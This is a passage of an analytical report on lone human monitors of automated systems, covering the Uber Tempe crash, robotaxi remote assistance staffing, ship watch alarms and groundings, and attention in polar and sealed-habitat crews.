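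### Probable cause and blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against complacency. The NTSB attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department oversaw the testing too loosely.

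Green agrees with almost all of this analysis but rejects its ranking of causes. NTSB itself wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Green argues that Vasquez's inattention after 72 uneventful laps was therefore a predictable result of the job, and that Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the death. He thinks safety agencies tend to treat the last person who could have intervened as the cause, and earlier decisions as background. NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, came close to Green's view in a concurring statement, calling the crash "predictable and avoidable" and attributing Vasquez's behaviour to the many trips on which nothing had gone wrong.

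The best reply is that losing concentration differs from arranging a distraction. The vigilance decrement can explain why someone watching the road fails to see a pedestrian, but not why Vasquez put her phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, even though Uber's rules forbade operators to use one. Green would answer that she had learned from dozens of uneventful laps that it was safe, and he cites research in which people supervising automated cars spent more time on other activities as their trust grew.

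Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 other operators who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber seldom checked, so the true number was probably higher. The unwatched recordings could have shown whether Vasquez's behaviour was unusual or common. A court has to decide how much responsibility one person bears, but a company choosing a crew only needs to know that some operators will behave this way, and Uber's disciplinary records already showed this.

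Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in each car. The operator in the driver's seat now only watched the road and took over when necessary, while the passenger did the tagging and acted as a second monitor. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours per shift to four, with a break after two.

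Uber also changed the car. It kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, removed the one-second delay and programmed the software to allow for pedestrians anywhere on the road. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because Uber changed the crew, cameras, software and speed together, no one could tell from its later safety record how much the second person contributed. Uber sold the self-driving unit to Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, in 2021.

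### What one crash can show about a second person

The timing of the crash doesn't establish that removing the second operator caused the death, because there is no comparison group. Uber's crash records cover about 18 months, from September 2016 to March 2018, and its cars had one operator for roughly the last five. If crew size made no difference and the cars drove the same distance every month, a single fatal crash would still have a 28 percent chance of falling in the one-operator period. If the fleet drove more in the later months, the chance was higher. The records list 37 other crashes and incidents, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, so they are weak evidence of how well Uber's operators were monitoring. Uber also stopped carrying passengers in November 2017, so operators stopped being observed by passengers and by a colleague at about the same time.

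The least convincing argument for a second person is that they might have spotted Herzberg at the last moment. A passenger has no brake pedal, so within two to four seconds the tagger would have had to look up from the laptop, see her and shout, and Vasquez would then have had to look up and brake. Skitka's co-pilots faced a similar problem, because they could only act through the pilot.

A colleague would more plausibly have helped earlier, because few people would stream a show for 40 minutes beside someone who could report them. The Berlin subjects kept checking because they expected feedback, and two people in the front of a car can see what each other is doing. A camera that sounds an alarm might deter phone use just as well without a second salary. The crash is therefore good evidence against leaving a lone operator unobserved, but it doesn't show whether to use a colleague or a camera.

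### Driverless cars in 2026

Many robotaxis now carry no operator at all. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, cites International Energy Agency figures showing that the worldwide commercial fleet more than doubled in a year, to about 8,000 robotaxis. By March 2026, customers in more than 20 cities could pay for a ride without a safety driver. Some companies still put an employee in the car. Tesla, for example, opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat, a job much the same as the one Vasquez had.

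Driverless services rely instead on remote assistants, who give advice when a car's software cannot resolve a situation. *Advice, not control* (2026), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, gives the clearest staffing figures. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond to requests for information from the cars rather than watching any car continuously, and the software can reject their advice.

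Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request human help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an inquiry into seven American developers, all of which refused to disclose the frequency. But Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each person on duty, so even if they worked without a pause, they could give each ride less than two minutes of help on average.

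Some companies have working arrangements that address the failings at Uber. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a workspace policy that limits the use of personal devices, though Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. In a reply published with Interiano's, the shuttle and robotaxi developer May Mobility wrote that its assistants take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The company keeps their phones out of reach and blocks video streaming on their workstations. Managers also watch the assistants in real time, so even an assistant who is helping a car alone is observed.

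Staffing rules vary. After the Tempe crash, Pennsylvania issued voluntary guidance that tests above 25 miles per hour should have either a second operator in the front or a single operator with enhanced training. In 2019, every developer testing there used two people, according to the NTSB. California at that time required a human operator in the car for ordinary testing and continuous remote monitoring of the vehicle's status for driverless testing. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule, according to the website Human Progress. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no American federal standards for remote assistance as of March 2026, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that he had urged federal safety officials to investigate.

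One assistant can serve dozens of cars because the cars can reach a safe state by themselves. Vasquez had to notice an error without any warning and correct it within seconds. A driverless car that detects a problem can stop and request help, so a slow answer usually causes a delay rather than a death. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull off the freeway if nobody responds. The assistant no longer has to keep watch for hours, but must understand an unfamiliar scene quickly and give sound advice.

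Stopping is not always safe, since a car stranded in a traffic lane is a hazard. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that some Waymo staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of the lane at 2 miles per hour, though they had done so only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

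The larger weakness is that remote assistants who wait for requests cannot catch errors that the car does not detect. The software in Tempe repeatedly relabelled Herzberg but never requested help, so a remote assistant would have had no prompt to intervene.

Human advice can also introduce errors. An NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance, but cars request guidance when their software cannot resolve a situation, which is also when the software is least able to detect errors in that guidance.

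## Lone watchkeepers on ships under autopilot

Ships ran on automation that could not detect its own errors long before robotaxis did. A basic autopilot holds whatever compass heading the crew has set, even after the ship should have turned and even with rocks or another vessel ahead. It gives no warning because it has not broken down, so the officer on the bridge has to notice that the ship is going the wrong way.

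### Who keeps a bridge watch

The officer of the watch checks the ship's position, follows other traffic by eye and radar, and alters course at each planned turn. A fully staffed watch also has a lookout, usually a seaman with no other task, who reports anything seen or heard. A lookout can point out a ship ahead and will notice if the officer has fallen asleep, but may not know that a turn is due.

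International collision rules require every ship to keep a proper lookout at all times. The STCW Code, the international standard for seafarers' training and watchkeeping, lets the officer on watch be the only lookout in daylight. This must be clearly safe given the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and somebody must be able to come to the bridge at once. After dark, the officer needs a separate lookout.

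These conditions mostly concern how much one person can see and handle. An officer short of sleep can nod off even in bright sunshine, and under the daylight exception nobody else is on the bridge to notice.

### How a watch alarm works

Ships therefore also carry a bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS), which sounds unless the person on duty shows signs of being awake. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the requirement in June 2009, and the alarm must run whenever the ship is under way at sea.

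The master sets an interval of 3 to 12 minutes. When it runs out, a light flashes on the bridge. If the officer does not reset the system within 15 seconds, a buzzer sounds there. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds in the cabin of the master or a backup officer. If nobody responds within a further 90 seconds, the alarm sounds where other crew members can hear it, though large ships may allow up to three minutes. A reset at any stage starts the interval again. Some systems reset only when someone presses a button, while others also reset when someone uses bridge equipment or moves in front of a sensor.

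The later stages make the sleeping crew a backup for the officer. Someone alone on board would get only the light and the buzzer.

The alarm detects signs of activity but doesn't track the ship's course. An officer who is absorbed in paperwork or has misread the radar can reset it every few minutes and still run aground. With movement sensors, the officer doesn't have to press a button, but someone shifting in a chair while asleep might also reset the alarm.

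A long interval also leaves the ship less sea room. At 16 knots, a ship covers 3.2 nautical miles, or about 6 kilometres, in 12 minutes. In three minutes, the shortest setting, it covers about 1.5 kilometres, but the officer may have to press the button 120 times in a six-hour watch.

### NCL Salten: asleep with the alarm off

At 05:06 on 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship NCL Salten ran ashore at Byneset, near Trondheim in Norway, after it went straight on instead of turning to starboard for the port of Orkanger. *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the ship was travelling at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. The second officer admitted that he had fallen asleep while alone on watch.

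The watch alarm on the *NCL Salten* was off, and the court found that the captain had failed to switch it on when the ship left port (Levold, 2026, *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtinga*). When he went off watch at midnight, he took the key with him, so nobody else could switch it on.

The captain told the court that he had forgotten. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reports that he was still preoccupied with a problem about the ship's cargo and draught while handing over to the second officer. The court accepted that he had been inattentive rather than deliberately careless, and in August 2026 it gave him a 30-day suspended sentence. The second officer denies criminal guilt, and Levold expected his case to reach court that autumn.

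Both people at the handover had a chance to notice that the alarm was off, and the second officer then had another five hours to notice it. Set to 12 minutes, the alarm would have prompted him about 25 times in that period unless other equipment kept resetting it. He could not have switched it on without the key, but he could have called the captain. Skurtveit (2026), in *Kaptein og styrmann er tiltalte etter konteinarskipet gjekk på land i Trondheim*, reported that prosecutors also accused the captain of failing to establish routines for using the alarm. A checklist at each handover would have made it harder to overlook that the alarm was off.

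The Norwegian Maritime Authority thought the alarm might have prevented the grounding, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reported the reply of the captain's lawyer, who said that at the ship's speed the accident could have happened anyway. The lawyer is right if the officer fell asleep in about the last 12 minutes, because the ship could then have reached the shore before the alarm sounded. But the prosecutors described a prolonged period without active control. If they are right, the alarm would have sounded well before the ship ran aground, and would then have woken others if the officer slept through it.

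The officer may have been legally allowed to keep watch alone. According to a post in *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, a seafarers' forum thread, the lookout left at 04:20 and the ship grounded in bright daylight and clear weather. This is weak evidence, but it fits the daylight exception. The ship had 16 people on board, including at least three deck officers, so a shortage of people does not by itself explain why only one was on the bridge.

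### Solong: awake, by the master's account

On 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong hit the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate off the east coast of England at about 16 knots. The collision ignited the tanker's cargo of aviation fuel and killed Mark Pernia, a Solong crew member. Solong's master, Vladimir Motin, returned to the bridge at 07:00 and kept watch alone until the collision at 09:47, according to the BBC's *Ships had no lookouts before crash, says report*.

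Like NCL Salten, Solong had its watch alarm off. Motin denied sleeping or leaving the bridge. He said he had tried to turn, pressed the wrong button and failed to disengage the autopilot, then became confused when the ship did not respond. According to The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites "Complacency and Arrogance"* (2026), the judge called his version "extremely implausible". A jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter in February 2026, though the verdict does not establish that he slept, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

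Which safeguard would have helped depends on what Motin was doing. If he was asleep, a watch alarm could have woken him or called someone else. If he was awake but not paying attention, he could have kept resetting it. If he pressed the wrong button, as he told the court, the alarm would not have helped because he was busy trying to steer, but a second officer might have noticed that the autopilot was still engaged.

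By his own account, Motin also acted very late. The court heard that the tanker had been visible on radar for more than 30 minutes, in which time Solong would have covered eight nautical miles at 16 knots. It also heard that Motin waited until the tanker was one mile away before trying to turn. That left him less than four minutes to notice that the turn had failed and try something else. He did not slow the ship or sound an alarm.

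A lookout relying on eyesight might have had even less time. Investigators reported patchy visibility of 0.25 to 2 nautical miles in the area. At Solong's speed, a lookout would have seen the tanker about seven and a half minutes before impact at the best visibility and less than one minute before at the worst. Someone watching the radar could have warned of the collision much earlier. A second person who follows the navigation is therefore the safeguard best suited to this accident, but that job requires more training than looking out of the window.

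Stena Immaculate had no dedicated lookout either. Its operator, Crowley, replied that anchored ships have different watch requirements and that the tanker had complied with them, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch said in its interim report (MAIB, 2025) that it would examine watchkeeping, manning and fatigue on both ships. It does not appear to have published a final report by early December 2026.

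### Why crews disable their own safeguards

MAIB has found the same safeguards missing on many ships. In the most thoroughly documented case, the crew routinely went without them. The cargo ship Danio ran onto the Farne Islands, off the coast of Northumberland, at 03:30 on 16 March 2013. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Danio* (2014) describes how the chief officer, alone on the bridge, sat down on a sofa, put drops in an infected eye, leaned his head back to keep the drops in, and fell asleep. The impact woke him. By then the ship had held the same heading for more than four hours.

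Danio had a working watch alarm, but the crew kept it permanently switched off. The master had also stood the previous watch alone without the alarm, partly after dark. The ship's records named the cook and a seaman as lookouts, but neither had acted as one. Two of the six people on board held lookout qualifications, and the master did not know about one of those qualifications until after the accident.

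Falsified work records concealed how tired the officers were. The chief officer had worked 17 hours on 14 March, with two six-hour watches and five hours supervising cargo. His record showed only two hours of cargo work, which brought the total to exactly 14 hours, the legal maximum. The crew entered their hours in a spreadsheet whose cells turned red when somebody exceeded a limit, then adjusted the figures until the red disappeared. A port inspector had found falsified records on the ship in 2009, but the company's internal auditors missed the bypassed safeguards.

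MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards*, a warning to the industry published in November 2023, lists reasons for similar behaviour on other ships. Crews tend to see the alarm as a nuisance, especially if they have to keep pressing a button because the system does not register their use of other equipment. Each prompt seems unnecessary to an officer who is awake, and after many such prompts, an officer who has never fallen asleep on watch may feel sure of not needing the alarm.

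The reasons for doing without a lookout are more economic. MAIB found that daily maintenance took priority on ships with minimum or near-minimum crews. In mid-March there are about twelve hours of darkness, so Danio's two qualified seamen would each have spent about six hours a night on lookout. The master would have had to cut other work or the seamen's rest to free those hours. Sending the lookout to bed has an immediate benefit, and the added risk usually has no visible consequence.

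MAIB warns that leaving the alarm's key or code on the bridge makes the alarm easy to disable. But taking the key away can also keep the alarm off, as happened on NCL Salten, where the captain removed the key when the alarm wasn't running. An alarm that starts automatically with the autopilot, and that only the master can stop, would avoid both failures. IMO's technical standard already provides for an automatic mode, but ships can have manual modes as well.

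MAIB also notes that some ships' voyage data recorders, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box, do not record whether the alarm is on, so auditors cannot check its use afterwards. A recorder deters misuse only if it captures the relevant fact and somebody reviews the recording, which Uber seldom did.

As well as having a lookout on the bridge, a ship needs the officer and lookout to work together. In 2022, the freight ferry Commodore Goodwill collided with the fishing boat L'Ecume II off Jersey, killing three fishers. *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse* (Davies, 2026) reports that investigators for the Bahamas, where the ferry was registered, blamed sleep-deprived crew and a "normalised" culture of not integrating lookouts. A lookout who does not know what the officer has already seen, or who hesitates to speak up, may add little to the watch.

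### Why two officers are too few

MAIB had argued since its *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004) that crews were too small. The study examined accidents from 1994 to 2003 and found that a third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night, and that a third of all the accidents at night involved a sole watchkeeper. MAIB concluded that a master and one other officer were too few to share a ship's watches, because both became exhausted and the master could not do the rest of the job properly.

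The working-time limits quoted in the Danio report leave a crew with two watchkeeping officers little time for other work. If the officers divide the day equally, each stands watch for 12 hours out of 24, or 84 hours a week at sea. An international labour convention lets countries either limit work to 72 hours a week or require at least 77 hours of rest. Under the first option, a full week of two-officer watches is illegal. Under the second, an officer may work 91 hours, which leaves seven hours a week for other duties. Both options allow 14 hours of work in any one day, so a 12-hour watch day leaves two hours for paperwork, drills, maintenance and trouble.

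A third watchkeeper cuts each officer's watches to 56 hours a week and allows a pattern of four hours on and eight off. Project Horizon, a European study of seafarers' fatigue, found that watchkeepers on this pattern were less sleepy than those working six hours on and six off.

Adding a third officer would address fatigue by giving the officers more rest, but the watchkeeper would still be alone on the bridge. NCL Salten had at least three deck officers, and one of them still fell asleep. A ship may need a lookout as a second monitor in addition to a third officer.

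In response to the 2004 study, the UK tried to secure an international rule requiring at least three watchkeepers on commercial cargo ships, but too few countries supported it. After the Danio accident, MAIB recommended trying again with European partners, this time for a rule requiring ships on short sea routes to carry a master and at least two other watchkeeping officers.

Cost probably explains much of the resistance. On a ship like Danio, a third officer would raise the crew from six to seven, and the owner would also need to pay for leave cover. A country that required the extra officer when others did not would risk losing ships, because owners can register them elsewhere. Danio, for example, belonged to a German family firm, flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda and carried Polish, Russian and Filipino crew. The UK set the same minimum as Antigua and Barbuda for its own ships trading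 near the coast, and required an additional officer only for unlimited trading.

### What accident counts leave out

Governments that doubted the case for larger crews could also have pointed to a gap in the evidence. The 2023 warning gives the clearest count. After the watch alarm became a requirement in June 2009, MAIB completed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts (impacts with fixed or floating objects). In 20 of them, about one in four, there was a sole watchkeeper at night or in poor visibility, a disabled alarm, or both. This does not show that these conditions caused a quarter of the accidents, or that they made an accident more likely.

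To find out how much riskier it is to sail without the safeguards, one would compare accident rates:

risk ratio = (accidents without safeguards ÷ hours without safeguards) ÷ (accidents with safeguards ÷ hours with safeguards)

MAIB's count supplies the two numbers of accidents, 20 and 61. Nobody has supplied the hours, which statisticians call exposure. The result depends entirely on them:

| Share of sailing hours without the safeguards | Risk ratio implied by 20 accidents in 81 |
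|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.3 |

The effect of bypassing the safeguards can't be judged from the count without knowing how often crews do it. If they do it for a tenth of their time at sea, the count suggests that it triples the risk. If they do it for a quarter of the time, the count suggests no effect. At half the time, the safeguards would appear to make accidents more likely, which is hard to believe but arithmetically possible. The 2004 finding about night-time accidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many ships sail at night with a sole watchkeeper.

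Even with good exposure data, the count of 20 could not show whether a missing lookout matters more than a disabled alarm, because it combines the two failings. Ships without lookouts may also have tired crews, old equipment or careless managers, any of which could cause accidents. And MAIB chooses which accidents to investigate in depth, so its 81 cases may not be typical. A useful study would compare similar ships on similar routes at similar hours, and would need recorders that log whether the alarm is on during uneventful voyages as well as fatal ones.

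Individual investigations provide better evidence that the safeguards can help. Danio's officer slept until the ship hit the rocks, so it is easy to see how an alarm or a lookout would have interrupted the events that led to the grounding. This is a good reason to require alarms and lookouts, but it doesn't show how many accidents they would prevent across a fleet.

### Uncrewed vessels with the watch ashore

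Some operators have taken the crew off the vessel and supervise it from shore. Shore staff can go home after a shift, which solves the problem of overworked officers on long voyages, but someone still has to notice when the vessel is heading into danger.

At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, the 4.58-metre uncrewed survey vessel X18 collided with Iceni Legend, a boat carrying technicians to wind turbines, in a wind farm about 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe, England. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck. Iceni Legend took on water through its damaged bow but returned to port under its own power. None of the six people on board was hurt.

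MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (September 2026) establishes these facts but does not yet give a cause. The investigators have looked at the conditions on the day, visibility and communication between the two vessels, and the rules for uncrewed craft. Until they publish their conclusions, the collision is not evidence that X18's remote supervision failed. The three crew aboard Iceni Legend did not prevent the collision either.

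The interim report lists X18's minimum safe manning as zero. That figure counts only people on board, so it doesn't show how many were watching from shore, how many other vessels they had to supervise, or whether anyone was checking their work. A staffing rule for an uncrewed vessel has to cover the control room as well. Stopping may not be safe for a small craft with larger boats moving around it, as with a robotaxi in a traffic lane.

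The IMO has been writing a code for autonomous ships. It planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and a binding one in 2030. In 2023, the IMO working group preparing for the code agreed that a human master should be responsible for every such ship, whatever its level of autonomy. The master could be ashore but should have the means to intervene when necessary.

These principles establish who is responsible, but not how many people must be on duty. A master ashore may have the authority and controls to prevent a collision but still notice the danger too late, as Motin said he did. If the binding code doesn't set numbers either, each country will have to decide how many supervisors a remote operation needs, just as each now decides how many officers a ship like Danio must carry. Owners could then have the same incentive to register their ships where the requirement is lowest.

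## Polar winter crews and sealed habitats: what isolation does to attention

People who supervise a vessel from shore go home when their shift ends, but members of a winter crew in Antarctica live with the same few colleagues for months, and nobody can relieve them. They are seldom alone on duty, but much of what researchers know about attention during long isolation comes from testing these crews or volunteers sealed into mock spacecraft.

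### A winter without relief

Concordia, a French-Italian station on the high Antarctic plateau, has a winter crew of about 10 to 14. It is 950 kilometres from the nearest coast and 560 kilometres from the nearest other station (Abeln, MacDonald-Nethercott and colleagues, 2015, *Exercise in Isolation*). The temperature averages −65 °C from February to November, and the sun does not rise for about three of those months. Vehicles cannot reach the station in that cold, so anyone who falls ill or stops coping has to stay.

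Concordia stands 3,233 metres above sea level, and its thin polar air holds about as little oxygen as air at 3,880 metres on the equator. *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions* (Barkaszi, Takács and colleagues, 2016) reports that the crew's daytime blood oxygen was typically 89 to 94 percent, compared with a normal 96 to 100. Stations at sea level share the darkness and isolation but not the altitude, so a result from Concordia doesn't necessarily apply to them.

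*Circadian Levels of Serum Melatonin and Cortisol* (Premkumar, Sable and colleagues, 2012) followed 20 men for a year at Maitri, India's permanent Antarctic station. Each man served as night watchman about every ten days, while most of the others slept. This watch is the closest situation in these studies to a lone operator's, but the researchers tested the men mainly in the morning and not during the watch.

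### Winter-over syndrome

Van Puyvelde, Gijbels and colleagues (2022), in *Living on the edge*, describe winter-over syndrome in polar crews as a cluster of lost sleep, impaired thinking, low mood and friction with colleagues. According to *Antarctica challenges the new horizons in predictive, preventive, personalized medicine*, about 95 percent of the team at a Ukrainian station had symptoms such as poor sleep, headaches and low mood in winter, compared with half in other seasons.

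The Maitri results are milder. The men's average score on a depression scale rose from 5.0 in summer to 7.7 in winter, but scores up to 9 count as normal. None of the 20 men scored above the normal range in summer, four did in winter, and two still did when they left. Van Puyvelde and colleagues also cite a finding that 12.5 percent of Antarctic personnel met the criteria for a mental disorder after their stay. Without a figure for similar people who stayed at home, it is hard to know how much the winter contributed.

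The main objection to calling this a syndrome is that its symptoms often don't occur together. At Maitri, mood worsened in winter but sleep improved. The men fell asleep sooner, and 17 of them found their sleep restorative, up from 11 under the constant light of summer. At Concordia, Abeln and colleagues found that mood worsened in the four least active of eight men and held steady in the four most active. Exercise may have protected the active men, or men in low spirits may have stopped exercising. Winter-over syndrome is therefore more useful as a list of symptoms to watch for than as a single condition.

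Lost sleep is probably the most serious item on the list for an operator. Without daylight to set it, the body clock can drift out of step with bedtime. *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance* reports that this mismatch affected almost a fifth of sleep episodes during Antarctic winters, and that people slept over an hour less in those episodes than during their biological night.

### The third-quarter effect

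In 1991, Bechtel and Berning proposed that people in isolation feel worst in the third quarter of their stay, whatever its length. The reasoning, as *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* explains it, is that the novelty has worn off by the halfway point but the end is still far away. Mood should recover in the last quarter, when the end is near.

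A systematic review, *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions*, found inconsistent support for a third-quarter decline in mood, so the pattern is a weak basis for scheduling extra checks in those months. Three of seven teams reported more negative feelings in the third quarter. If each team's mood had worsened in one randomly chosen quarter, three or more of the seven would have worsened in the third about 24 percent of the time. The two teams studied for over a year both reported worse mood about twelve months in, which could mean that elapsed time matters more than the fraction of the mission completed.

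Winter darkness makes the Antarctic evidence harder to interpret. If a nine-month winter at Concordia starts in mid-February, its third quarter begins around the start of July, when the sun has been down for two months. A low mood at that point could come from the darkness, from how far the crew is through its stay, or from both.

Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars, isolated a crew without the polar night. Six men spent 520 days in a sealed habitat in Moscow, from June 2010 to November 2011. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, found no third-quarter effect in any of their measures. Depressive symptoms increased in the second half, but mostly in one man, and the average barely fell in the last quarter. A study of only six men cannot rule out the effect, and *Human social isolation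 and stress*, a later review, still calls it controversial.

Some researchers accept that people change at this stage but doubt that they are coping badly. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* describes winterers whose energy, positive feelings and efforts to cope decreased while their negative feelings stayed the same. It suggests that this "hibernation" may be a good way to get through a harsh winter. It could still be a bad state for a lone operator, who sometimes has to look for faults that haven't triggered an alarm. A mood questionnaire might not detect the problem, because the operator may feel fine.

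### What the attention tests found

Barkaszi and colleagues gave attention tests to 13 men at Concordia in 2011, about every six weeks from February to November. In one task, the men judged whether tones were short or long while ignoring occasional changes in pitch. In the other, they reported which way an arrow pointed when the arrows beside it pointed the same or the opposite way. The researchers expected performance to drop in midwinter.

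Instead, the men became faster. Among the ten men with usable results on the tone task, the average response time to ordinary tones fell from about 615 milliseconds in the first session to 582 in the sixth, with no loss of accuracy. Brain recordings showed no significant change in the signals linked to frontal attention. Barkaszi and colleagues concluded that Antarctic conditions had not harmed the men's thinking and attributed the extra speed to practice.

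That conclusion goes a little too far. The researchers had no results from before the expedition, so they could not have detected a loss that set in when the men reached the station. They also had no comparison group at home. If such a group had improved by 60 milliseconds with the same practice, the men's improvement of 33 milliseconds would suggest impairment.

Abeln and colleagues tested members of the same crew with three brain-training games and found no effect of isolation or exercise on their scores. Eight of the 13 volunteers completed the tests, and the researchers compared the four active men with the four inactive ones. In groups that small, a difference reaches statistical significance only if nearly every man in one group outscores every man in the other. Men who were struggling may also have been more likely to drop out.

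At Maitri, Premkumar and colleagues used a broader set of tests in summer and again in winter, including memory for strings of digits, sorting cards by a changing rule and a 14-minute test of sustained attention. Most group averages hardly changed, and the men responded faster in a test with two possible answers. In arithmetic, they went from 13 equations a minute to about 16. Premkumar and colleagues say both speed and accuracy improved, but in their own figures accuracy fell from 91 percent to 78 percent. If their totals count equations attempted, the men got about 43 right both times but made more mistakes in winter, which is worse for a lone operator, whose mistakes nobody checks.

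Although average scores held steady, men with higher scores for depression, anxiety and stress did worse on digit memory, card sorting and sustained attention. This fits the idea that winter impairs some people through their mood. But the researchers ran many comparisons on only 20 men, so a few links could be due to chance. Men with lower mood may also have scored worse before they arrived.

### Confinement and lost sleep in HERA

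NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) is a sealed two-storey habitat in Houston. For *Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction* (2020), Nasrini, Hermosillo and colleagues tested 32 people there in eight crews of four. Four crews stayed for one week and four for two. Crew members practised ten short tests of abilities such as memory, reasoning and vigilance before the mission, then took them every day during it.

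The crews got faster on nine of the ten tests, and their accuracy held steady or improved. Practice could be masking a small decline, because accuracy improved on only two tests, whereas astronauts and mission controllers in an earlier study had improved on several others. The researchers could not tell whether confinement had limited the crews' improvement or whether the tablet computers used in HERA explained the difference.

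The missions also included one night of lost sleep. In the one-week missions, the crews stayed up until about 3 a.m. and then slept briefly. The only clear effect was that they became worse at recognising emotions in faces. In the two-week missions, they missed a whole night's sleep and stayed awake for about 40 hours. Their reactions in the vigilance test became slower and less accurate that night and the following evening, although the researchers had detected no decline from the two weeks of confinement.

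Those crews reported feeling tired and mentally fatigued, but no more stressed or unhappy than usual. Van Puyvelde and colleagues warn that people seldom notice how much fatigue has impaired them. Both can be true, because a person can feel tired without knowing how many signals they are missing.

### Mars-500 and the man with most of the lapses

Two weeks is much shorter than a polar winter or a flight to Mars. The Mars-500 crew wore wrist monitors for all 520 days and took a three-minute vigilance test twice on one day each week. The mission included a simulated landing halfway through, and messages to and from mission control were delayed for most of it.

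The men gradually became less active. Basner, Dinges and colleagues found in *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis and alterations of sleep* that each man spent 1.12 fewer hours a day awake and active in the last quarter of the mission than in the first. Each slept about 35 minutes more and spent about 32 more minutes resting while awake. Over the second half, the crew as a whole became faster and had fewer lapses on the vigilance test, probably because they slept more.

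One man, crewmember *f*, had increasing trouble falling asleep and averaged 6.5 hours of sleep a night, the least of the six. He accounted for 64 percent of the crew's lapses, roughly nine times as many as the other five men averaged. He also made almost half of the false starts, which means responding before the signal appeared.

Two others kept unusual hours. One increasingly split his sleep between the night and a daytime nap. The other lived on a cycle of almost 25 hours, so his bedtime moved about an hour later each day and returned to its starting point after about 25 days. For about a fifth of the mission, one or both were asleep while everyone else was awake, or awake while everyone else slept. This could be useful in a crew, because somebody is up at odd hours. A lone operator on a cycle of almost 25 hours would regularly be asleep when mission control expected an answer.

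A fourth man reported symptoms of depression in 93 percent of weeks, though usually too few to count as even mild depression. Only two of the six showed no disturbed behaviour or distress. Most of these differences appeared early and persisted, so Basner and colleagues suggested that a trial much shorter than the mission might identify vulnerable people. Before the mission, the man who reported symptoms of depression had scored lowest on a test of how favourably people tend to present themselves. Some of the others may have had symptoms they did not report, so a planner should not rely on a lone operator's word that all is well.

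Isolation with other people causes problems that a lone operator avoids. In an earlier Russian simulation, one volunteer left early, probably after a conflict in the crew. But the Mars-500 crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with one another, and a lone operator would still have to deal with mission control.

### Why an average can mislead

In all of these studies, the group's average holds steady or improves while some members get worse. Suppose six people take turns at a monitoring post, and at the start each misses 20 percent of failures. By midwinter, five have improved with practice and miss 14 percent, but the sixth is sleeping badly and misses 50 percent. The average is (5 × 14 + 50) ÷ 6, which is still 20 percent.

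If the crew notices that the sixth person is struggling, it can take that person off the rota. The other five then each stand a fifth more watches, and the miss rate falls to 14 percent. Even if the crew does not notice, the overall miss rate is only 20 percent, because the struggling member is on duty a sixth of the time. The average is a reasonable planning figure for a crew that can share the work like this.

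If the planner sends one of the six alone, the miss rate will be 14 percent five times in six and 50 percent one time in six, with nobody to take over. No mission will have the average rate of 20 percent. The planner needs to know how badly the worst-affected people do, how common they are and whether anyone can identify them beforehand, none of which can be learned from the average.

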